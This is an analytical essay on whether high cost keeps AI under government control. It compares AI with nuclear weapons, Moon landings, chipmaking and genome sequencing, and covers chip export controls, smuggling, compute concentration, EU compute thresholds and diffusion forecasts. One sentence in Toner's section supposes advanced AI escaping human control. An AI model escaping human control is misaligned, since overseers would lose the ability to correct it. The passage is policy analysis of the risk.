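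K-25 cost $512 million, or roughly $5.6 billion in 2014 prices, about 280 times the $20 million figure. This comparison exaggerates the fall in cost because K-25 had a much larger capacity. The $20 million also leaves out the cost of designing a weapon and of the years a country may spend learning to make centrifuges that don't break.

Whole nuclear weapons programmes got cheaper too. President F.W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the country's nuclear bombs had cost less than 800 million rand, about $250 million at the exchange rate of the time. This was the government's own figure for a secret programme, but even a cost several times higher would be a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's.

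Joshua Pollack, an arms-control researcher, compared the GDP of ten countries in the year each first tested a nuclear bomb or could have. The table shows six of them, taken from Arms Control Wonk's *Bombs and Dollars* (2017), and adds the full cost of the Manhattan Project, about $15 billion in 1990 dollars, as a share of each country's GDP.

| Country and year | GDP (1990 dollars) | Manhattan Project's total cost as a share |
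|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | $1,645 billion | 0.9% |
| China, 1964 | $450 billion | 3% |
| Britain, 1952 | $358 billion | 4% |
| Pakistan, 1998 | $139 billion | 11% |
| North Korea, 2006 | $25 billion | 59% |
| Israel, 1967 | $17 billion | 89% |

Israel and North Korea can't have spent anything like that, so they must have found a much cheaper way to build a bomb. Pollack concludes that resources are not the main factor in who gets the bomb. His list can't fully establish this, because it includes only countries that succeeded. Testing whether cost stopped others requires data on countries that never built a bomb.

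### Why so few states have it

The bomb spread more slowly as it got cheaper, which suggests that cost was not the main barrier. On Pollack's dates, four countries followed the United States between 1945 and 1964, about one every five years. Five more have followed in the 62 years since, about one every twelve. Part of the slowdown may be that the countries that most wanted a bomb built one first. Still, many people had expected the opposite. Before China's first test, Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported Senator Albert Gore's warning that centrifuges had put weapons-grade uranium within reach of many nations, and suggested that everybody might soon have a bomb. Gore was broadly right about the technology, but most of those nations never built a bomb.

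Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. Most countries with the capability, including Sweden and Italy, did not build a weapon. Thirty-two states have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the hardest part of making a bomb, and fewer than a third of them built one.

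Kemp's explanation for this restraint is political. Many capable states have good economic and security ties with the United States that a bomb would put at risk, and most have promised in a treaty not to build one. Horowitz makes a similar point about American allies, which accept the obligations of an alliance instead of paying for their own weapons. Kemp therefore argues that policy should concentrate on why states want the bomb. He still sees a small role for technology controls, because they made things harder for governments that were already bad at running research, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's.

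Statistical studies give industry a larger role. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, recorded when countries explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it hasn't already taken it:

*chance this year = baseline chance × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as having a military rival, and each *b* measures its effect. If *b* is 0.7 for a yes-or-no characteristic, having that characteristic doubles the chance. Singh and Way counted a country as industrially capable if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. They found that economic development, industrial capability, external threats and the lack of a great-power protector all raised the chance of proliferation.

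Jo and Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), used a more detailed measure of technical capability that included uranium deposits, nitric acid production and nuclear engineers. This measure helped explain which states started weapons programmes, and economic capacity helped explain which ones acquired weapons.

These results conflict with Kemp's less than they seem to. Both studies cover decades when enrichment was very hard and later decades when it was easier, so an average over the whole period can show a strong effect of industry even if that effect later faded. Industrial countries also differ in their motives, since a large power is more likely to have a serious rival. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb, which is too few for any statistical method to separate many causes reliably.

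The measures are also crude. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticises even the best studies for relying on broad industrial indicators and experience with research reactors, rather than on whether a country has the plants that make fissile material. Having a steel industry is weak evidence that it does. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested a model against Singh and Way's categories and found that the model predicted proliferation better when it included social factors as well as technical ones, but admits that it isn't perfectly calibrated.

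Technical capability can even make a weapon less attractive. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that a nuclear power program gives a country skills it could use to build weapons. But he argues that the program also draws attention to any secret weapons work and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may depend on foreign suppliers.

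Enrichment plants have become easier to hide as well as cheaper. Inspectors could hardly miss a plant like K-25, whereas Kemp considers a hidden centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect. Detection is still possible, as in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz before it was operating.

### Nobody followed Apollo

Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. The entry cost can't explain why the United States stopped, because it had already paid that cost and needed only to keep buying rockets and spacecraft. It stopped because it no longer wanted further landings enough to pay for them. Apollo is therefore a weaker example of cost keeping a technology in few hands than it first appears.

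The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon, but its rocket, the N1, failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government cancelled the programme soon afterwards. Rivalry between design bureaus hurt the effort as well as a shortage of money, so Horowitz's organisational barrier partly explains the failure. The Americans had also already achieved the main goal of landing first.

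Several economies could later have afforded a Moon landing. Apollo's peak spending, about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars, would be roughly 0.2 per cent of today's GDP in China or the European Union. China now aims to land astronauts by 2030, which suggests that a rich country will pay once it has a reason. Moon landings therefore provide little evidence that cost alone keeps rivals out, and none about control, since no government tried to stop another from attempting one.

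Horowitz contrasts AI with the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes with little prospect of commercial gain. Weak demand protected the American monopoly on Moon landings. AI lacks that protection because it has buyers all over the world, so Horowitz expected many more countries and companies to compete in it.

### Chips, where the chain holds best

Only three companies make leading-edge logic chips, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines they need. The argument that high cost keeps a technology under control depends on chokepoints like this. A buyer can't easily hide an EUV machine, which is about the size of a bus, or run it without regular support from ASML.

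The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced ones. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on equipment in 2023. The machine controls have worked fairly well. SMIC, China's leading logic chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more steps and wastes more chips than using EUV.

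The controls on finished chips have been less effective. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The United States extended the rule to cover the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, let sales resume that summer, and announced in December that it would also allow the more powerful H200.

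Smugglers also got round the rules. The Center for a New American Security, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how hard it is to track chips once they leave the factory.

An opinion piece from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that governments can't restrict AI chips in the way they can intercept fissile material, and calls the American controls porous and politically short-lived. Repeated changes of policy support the claim that the controls are short-lived. The claim that chips can't be restricted is too strong, because it applies to chips already on the market and much less to the machines that make them. The piece also points out that developers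 publish detailed accounts of their training methods, which no chip control can stop.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is only weeks old, so nobody knows how well it will work. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still be releasing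 models.

After four years of chip controls, Chinese developers' models are four to ten months behind on most tests. It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because nobody knows how far behind the developers would have been with free access to chips. Their shortage of computing power seems much larger than the gap in test scores, but efficient methods and distillation have partly made up for it.

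### China's attempt to build its own machines

Controls also give the country they target a reason to replace what it can't buy. In 2024 China set up the third round of its state chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. That would pay for roughly two leading-edge fabs, but ASML isn't allowed to sell China EUV machines at any price.

Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

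ASML's own history is a reason for caution about those dates. It had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV didn't appear until 2019. But China knows that the method works, and it can hire people who have done it before, much as Pakistan benefited from Khan's time at Urenco. If China succeeds by 2030, Dutch export controls will have delayed it by about a decade, which is a long time in AI.

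### The genome, which nobody kept expensive

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 on a budget of about $3 billion, and only one private company, Celera, seriously competed with it. A forecaster in 2000 might have classified genome sequencing as a technology limited to rich governments and a few large firms.

The high cost of sequencing a human genome did not last. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to just over $500 in 2022. Much of the fall came after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short fragments of DNA at once. UK Biobank, a British medical research project, has since sequenced the genomes of about 490,000 people. At the 2001 price, that would have cost about $47 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States.

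However, comparing $3 billion with a few hundred dollars isn't quite fair, because the original budget also paid for maps, new methods and the genomes of other species. Most laboratories today align DNA fragments to the reference sequence that the project released for free, rather than assembling a genome from scratch, so their costs are low partly because of the project's work.

At first, only a few actors could afford DNA sequencing or atomic bombs, but the costs of the two fell at very different speeds. The table compares them with Moon landings and AI training, using the estimates given earlier for the latter two.

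| What it buys | Period | Total fall in cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first crewed Moon landing | 1969 to 2028 (planned) | 2.8 times | 1.02 times |
| A uranium enrichment plant | 1945 to 2014 | About 280 times | 1.09 times |
| One human genome | 2001 to 2022 | About 180,000 times | 1.8 times |
| Repeating a frontier training run | Any three years | 15 to 59 times | 2.5 to 3.9 times |

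The cost of matching an existing AI model falls faster than the cost of sequencing did, and much faster than the cost of enrichment. The rows measure different things, and the enrichment plants differ in size, but these differences are unlikely to change the order. The comparison doesn't apply to the frontier, where costs are rising.

### Which links held?

The table shows whether high cost kept each technology in few hands, and whether that kept it under control. The nuclear case has two rows because high cost did less to limit who had the technology once centrifuges came into use.

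| Case | Did cost keep actors few? | Could outsiders see the work? | Did governments limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons before centrifuges | Partly | Often, because the plants were huge | Poorly: four countries followed the first |
| Nuclear weapons since the 1970s | Only a little | Less easily | Fairly well, mostly through politics |
| Moon landings | Unclear, since few wanted them | Yes | Nobody tried |
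| Making leading-edge chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Using AI chips | Less than for making them | Poorly once sold or rented | Partly, by causing delay |
| Genome sequencing | Only at first | Not tested | Nobody tried to keep it scarce |

Chipmaking is the only case where high cost has kept the technology in few hands and under control. This is because the most advanced technology keeps improving, which keeps the entry cost high, and because the few countries that supply chipmaking machines have mostly acted together.

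Governments limited the spread of the atomic bomb better after it became cheap than while it was expensive. They did this by offering allies protection and giving countries reasons other than expense not to build a weapon. High cost was therefore not necessary for control, nor was it sufficient, since the Soviet Union and China needed no one's permission and both built the bomb when it was most expensive.

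## Is AI a concentrated technology or a spreading one?

AI is concentrated at the frontier, but its capabilities spread quickly. Five companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and few developers can train the best models. But training a model to the same level three years later costs between a fifteenth and a sixtieth as much, and a comparable open-weight model usually becomes available within a year. Whether governments can control AI therefore depends on whether they want to control the most advanced systems of the day or a particular dangerous ability.

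### The case for controlling chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for treating AI as concentrated, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They score what goes into a model, and the finished model itself, on four properties that affect how easily a government can control it:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
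| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of over 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. A few companies dominate the supply. Algorithms are much harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to limit access to the RSA encryption method.

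No single label fits AI, as the table's last column shows. A trained model scores low on two of the four properties, while its chips score high on all four. Sastry and colleagues think rules on the use of AI won't be enough, because a single copy of a model runs on so few chips that nobody could reliably find it. They want governments to monitor AI development as well.

Sastry and colleagues' proposals start with a register of AI chips and reports from cloud companies on very large customers. A more drastic proposal would give each chip a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. Another would limit how fast chips can communicate outside a small authorised group, so that a company could use its chips for ordinary work but couldn't join them into a giant training cluster. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers could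 exploit remote switches and governments could abuse them, and would consider such measures only for extreme risks.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang liken AI chips to fissile material in a 2025 strategy paper. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) summarises their plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists: governments track advanced chips, developers guard the weights of models that could do great harm, and technical safeguards stop models from helping attackers. Only chip tracking depends on chips resembling uranium, while the other two measures address the ways AI resembles software.

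The same paper proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. This proposal also assumes that AI is concentrated, since a rival has to be able to find the project and damage something the project can't easily replace.

### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI measures the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents, converting each chip by its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The unit is rough, because chips with the same top speed can differ in usefulness. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 per cent of this compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

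Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million worldwide, or 8 to 9 per cent. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so a government that wanted to supervise frontier training could reach much of it through a few cloud companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that cloud companies have cut off customers before. Amazon's cloud service dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

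The supply of chips has become less dependent on one designer. Nvidia accounts for just over 60 per cent of total AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and chips designed by Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. But all three companies still depend mainly on TSMC to make their chips. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that supply could not grow quickly, and their argument has held up well. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, said chip production was limiting the growth of AI compute because new factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026).

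AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site citing the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

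China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

### What can outsiders see?

Outsiders can already find much of the world's AI compute without any power to inspect it. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which it estimated held 44 per cent of the total. In July, its list had covered just over 60 sites, three of them in China, and 27 per cent of the total, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The increase is probably due more to Epoch AI's search than to construction in those two months.

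The largest sites are getting easier to spot. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. The biggest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Individual chips are much harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, so the gap between the low and high estimates is equivalent to well over half of that compute. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

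These figures matter because smaller training runs don't need a giant site. Suppose an H100 does 10^15 operations a second, reaches 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling:

| Training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, half of GPT-4's | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, the same as Grok 4's | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |

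The first of these would fit in an ordinary data centre and need only 1 per cent as many chips as the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China. The second would be hard to miss in satellite images. Compute is detectable when someone gathers a lot of it in one place, as frontier training requires but repeating an older result does not.

### The case against nonproliferation

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she objects that Hendrycks and colleagues want to indefinitely prevent such abilities from spreading. She distinguishes between "frontier targets", such as knowing who is building the most advanced systems, and "fixed-capability targets", such as stopping a novice from getting help with smallpox. Limits on large clusters can help with frontier targets, but they help with fixed-capability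 targets only for a while, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

She illustrates this by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Centrifuges did make enrichment cheaper, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, so the comparison with AI fails on the amount of material required, which matters most to inspectors.

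Advocates of chip controls can reply that a delay is still worth having. Toner agrees, and says that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. She also supports export controls that limit who can build world-class clusters. Her argument doesn't cover the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

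In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more sceptical of controls. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match a frontier model within months. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. It would need new restrictions as training got cheaper, and a single breakthrough in efficiency could undo the whole system.

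They compare this with the American attempt to restrict encryption. The government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in saying that AI has no physical bottleneck. Chips are a bottleneck for anyone who wants to train frontier models, and a shortage has delayed Chinese developers. Their claim is much stronger for abilities that already exist. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure, but a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from the public.

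Their alternative is resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. They point out that for years anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than people can. Defenders used the same tools and knew their own systems better, so security improved. They admit that this took time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended. They also admit that resilience could fail too, because it needs patient coordination, which the US government is bad at.

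Biological attacks may also be harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore put checks on later steps, such as orders for synthetic DNA and access to dangerous materials, which remain physical, unlike model weights.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

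The European Union's AI Act applies a fixed compute threshold to a changing technology. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above that threshold, according to Pilz and colleagues.

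Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's training compute threshold by June 2025. The number must be higher now, but outsiders cannot count exactly because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, Grok 4's, used 50 times the threshold (Epoch AI).

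Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations has also become cheaper. It would cost about $19 million at GPT-4's cost per operation and $10 million at Grok 4's. If hardware has kept improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, it now costs about $7 million.

By this reasoning the threshold should rise. It would have to be 2.5 × 10^26 operations to equal half the largest known run, as it did when GPT-4 came out. But a regulator worried about what a model can do has reason to lower it. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the result that took 10^25 operations in March 2023 takes about 1.6 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. That would cost roughly $110,000, and a threshold that low would cover many small developers.

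Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's compute threshold but slightly outscores Grok 4. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, so the law can cover such models, but only if officials judge them by something other than compute.

Sastry and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators review such thresholds at least every year. They also noted that specialised models can be dangerous at much lower levels of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore set its reporting threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences and 10^26 for others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

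A compute threshold still has one practical advantage, because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that thresholds are useful for initial screening but can't be the entire regulatory system.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain how AI can spread without its leaders losing their lead. Their model has two steps:

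*operations = H(dollars)*

*performance = A(operations)*

*H* is the quality of the hardware and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time, so each dollar spent on training buys more performance. More actors can then afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and each actor gets more performance from the same budget, which it calls the performance effect.

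The paper draws these effects as curves without numbers, but the rates used earlier supply some. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and algorithms by 3, a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The paper's own example shows a similar rate. The cost of training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

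Suppose a large developer spends $500 million on a training run and is the first to reach capability X. A smaller company can spend $10 million and an individual $50,000, and all three budgets stay fixed.

| Years after the first run | Cost of reaching X | Large developer's effective compute (first run = 1) | Who can train a model with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 1 | Large developer |
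| 1 | $128 million | 3.9 | Large developer |
| 2 | $33 million | 15 | Large developer |
| 3 | $8.4 million | 59 | Smaller company too |
| 5 | $0.55 million | 900 | Smaller company too |
| 7 | $36,000 | 13,700 | Individual too |

The smaller company reaches X after 2.9 years. By then the large developer has 50 times as much effective compute as it started with, so the company is as far behind as before. If the large developer also raises its budget by 2.4 times a year, the trend for the most expensive training runs, it will have about 600 times the company's effective compute instead of 50 times.

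The lead can shrink if extra performance stops being useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from doing it better. Suppose a task needs ten times the effective compute of X, and using more doesn't make the result any more useful. With constant budgets, the large developer reaches that level after 1.7 years and the smaller company after 4.6, after which they are equal at that task.

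In competitive work, a small lead can matter for much longer. A trading firm with a slightly faster algorithm can take most of the profit, and a cyberattack may succeed only because the attacker's model is a little better than the defender's. So even when many people have a given capability, they may still lose to someone with a newer model.

This model is too simple because it assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The first two probably understate the leaders' advantage, since large developers have been raising their budgets and keeping their best methods secret. The third greatly overstates how long a capability stays scarce, because somebody may release or steal the weights long before the smaller company could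 afford to train its own model.

### Copies still need chips

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the need for chips to run a stolen or published model matters more as models do more of their work at the time of use. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference*

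A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26. The research Ord cites supports values from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, which would put the equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 operations. His example also assumes that the model can make good use of that much inference, but many methods stop helping well before that point.

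Heavy inference limits how many copies of a model anyone can run. By the earlier estimate, 80,000 chips can run a million agents nonstop. If each agent needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could run only 10,000. Stealing or releasing a model's weights would then matter less, because a thief would save the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, and an open-weight model would be less useful to anyone without a large cluster.

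This protection is temporary too, because the cost of running a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, so a hundredfold burden disappears in about two to three years. The burden also doesn't stop attackers who need only a few copies, as the GLM-5.3 test on Firefox showed.

Heavy inference also weakens some controls. Developers can spread inference over many smaller data centres, so governments would learn less from watching the largest ones. Heavy inference also undermines training-compute thresholds, since the 10^24 FLOP model in Ord's example is well below the EU's threshold. A regulator could try to count inference too, but would then be regulating how people use a model, which is harder to check than how developers trained it.

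This changes if developers use the extra inference during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program searched through thousands of continuations before each move, which made it much stronger than the underlying model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved model. Much of the benefit of the search ended up in the weights, so anyone with a copy could use it cheaply. Developers now use heavy inference in both training and deployment, so Ord's argument applies best to the newest abilities, before developers have trained them into cheaper models.

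### How long could control last?

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model that cost $500 million to train. Retraining is the slowest way for the ability to spread. The lower figures for retraining assume that efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year, and the higher ones assume 2.5-fold.

| Who gets the ability | Time after the closed model's release |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can run a large open-weight model | 4–10 months |
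| Anyone with a top gaming card | About a year or less |
| A company that trains its own for $10 million | 2.9–4.3 years |
| An individual who trains their own for $50,000 | 6.8–10 years |

Chip controls mostly affect the last two rows. The delay they cause depends on how much they raise the price of compute for the people they target:

*delay in years = ln(price increase) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)*

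Doubling the price delays a company with a fixed budget by six to nine months, and a tenfold increase delays it by 20 to 30 months. But the company doesn't have to wait if it can download a suitable model in the first year. Decisions about weights therefore matter more than decisions about chips for keeping a dangerous ability from terrorists. Chip controls can still help indirectly, because Chinese developers release most of the best open-weight models and need chips to train them.

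The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues would have to block both routes for as long as the ability stayed dangerous, even as the price of training fell towards what an individual can pay. Sastry and colleagues ask only that society use the delay, and its most powerful, controllable computers, to prepare defences against what people will later do with computers that can't be controlled.

Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. In 2025 she thought that abilities often took only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip. The table suggests a year or less, which makes preparation more urgent but less likely to succeed, since few hospitals could rebuild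 their computer systems in that time.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to delay AI's spread by a few months at most and would put most of the effort into resilience from the start. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of the long run in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that limits on spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows and block good uses along with bad ones, and they see adaptation as a complement to such limits.

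A government can also lengthen the buffer by learning about the danger sooner. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make leading developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. If a developer used a model internally for six months before releasing it, a government that knew from the beginning would have 10 to 16 months before an open-weight equivalent appeared, instead of 4 to 10. This would not require controlling anyone's chips, but it would depend on the developer's tests finding the ability.

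Some abilities may be so hard to defend against that preparation isn't enough. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments might then have to restrict the ability itself, or that developers might have to stop work together. A pause among the leaders would also work only for a limited time. If algorithms and hardware kept improving at the same rate, the company with $10 million would reach the leaders' level in about three years, and the pause would then have to include every company of its size.

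## How much does the choice of coding change a forecast?

The choice of coding can reverse a forecast. The worked example in this section estimates the chance that more than five independent actors will hold a new AI capability within ten years of the first actor to do so. The estimate is 0.11, 0.79 or 0.96, depending only on which costs the forecaster counts.

### Five past cases and three versions of AI

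Each past case has two scores from 0 to 1, one for entry cost and one for copying cost, with 1 the most expensive. All the scores are rough judgements meant to illustrate the method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

AI has three possible codings:

- **AI for millions of users (0.9, 0.8)** counts the data centres needed to run a model widely as part of the cost of copying it.
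- **Year-old AI (0.2, 0)** is a capability that first appeared a year ago, which an open-weight model can usually match by now. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- **New AI with free copies (0.9, 0)** is expensive to create, but copying the files costs nothing.

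The forecast is an average of the past outcomes, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, in which cases more like AI count for more. The weight of each case is:

*weight = e^(−d² ÷ 2h²)*

Here *d* is the distance between the case and AI, and *d*² is the squared difference in entry cost plus the squared difference in copying cost. The width *h* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With *h* = 0.4, a case identical to AI has a weight of 1, a case 0.4 away has 0.61, and a case 0.8 away has 0.14.

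Genome sequencing, for example, scores 0.8 on entry cost and 0.2 on copying cost. Its squared distance from new AI with free copies is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Dividing by 2h², which is 0.32, gives 0.156, and e^−0.156 is 0.855. The table shows the result of the same calculation for every case.

| Case (entry cost, copying cost) | More than five actors in ten years? | Weight: AI for millions | Weight: year-old AI | Weight: new AI, free copies |
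|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (0.9, 0.8) | No | 1.000 | 0.029 | 0.135 |
| Moon landing (1, 1) | No | 0.855 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| Leading-edge chips (0.9, 0.9) | No | 0.969 | 0.017 | 0.080 |
| Genome sequencing (0.8, 0.2) | Yes | 0.315 | 0.287 | 0.855 |
| Ordinary software (0.1, 0) | Yes | 0.018 | 0.969 | 0.135 |
| Total weight | | 3.158 | 1.308 | 1.248 |
| Weight of "yes" cases | | 0.333 | 1.256 | 0.991 |
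| **Forecast (yes ÷ total)** | | **0.11** | **0.96** | **0.79** |

### Where the method comes from

*A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011) presents this kind of average as a formal version of reasoning by analogy. One of its examples is estimating whether a PhD student will finish by looking at earlier students and giving more weight to the similar ones. The paper calls the result a "similarity-weighted frequency". Statisticians have used the same formula since 1964 under the name kernel regression, in which *h* is the bandwidth.

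An infinite *h* gives every case the same weight, so the forecast is the share of "yes" cases, here two out of five. A tiny *h* leaves only the cases almost identical to the new one. Shalizi (2024), in *Using Nonparametric Smoothing in Regression*, explains that a small width makes the result noisier because it averages over fewer cases, while a large one brings in cases that aren't much like the target. According to *Kernel regression estimation I*, the width matters much more than the shape of the weighting curve.

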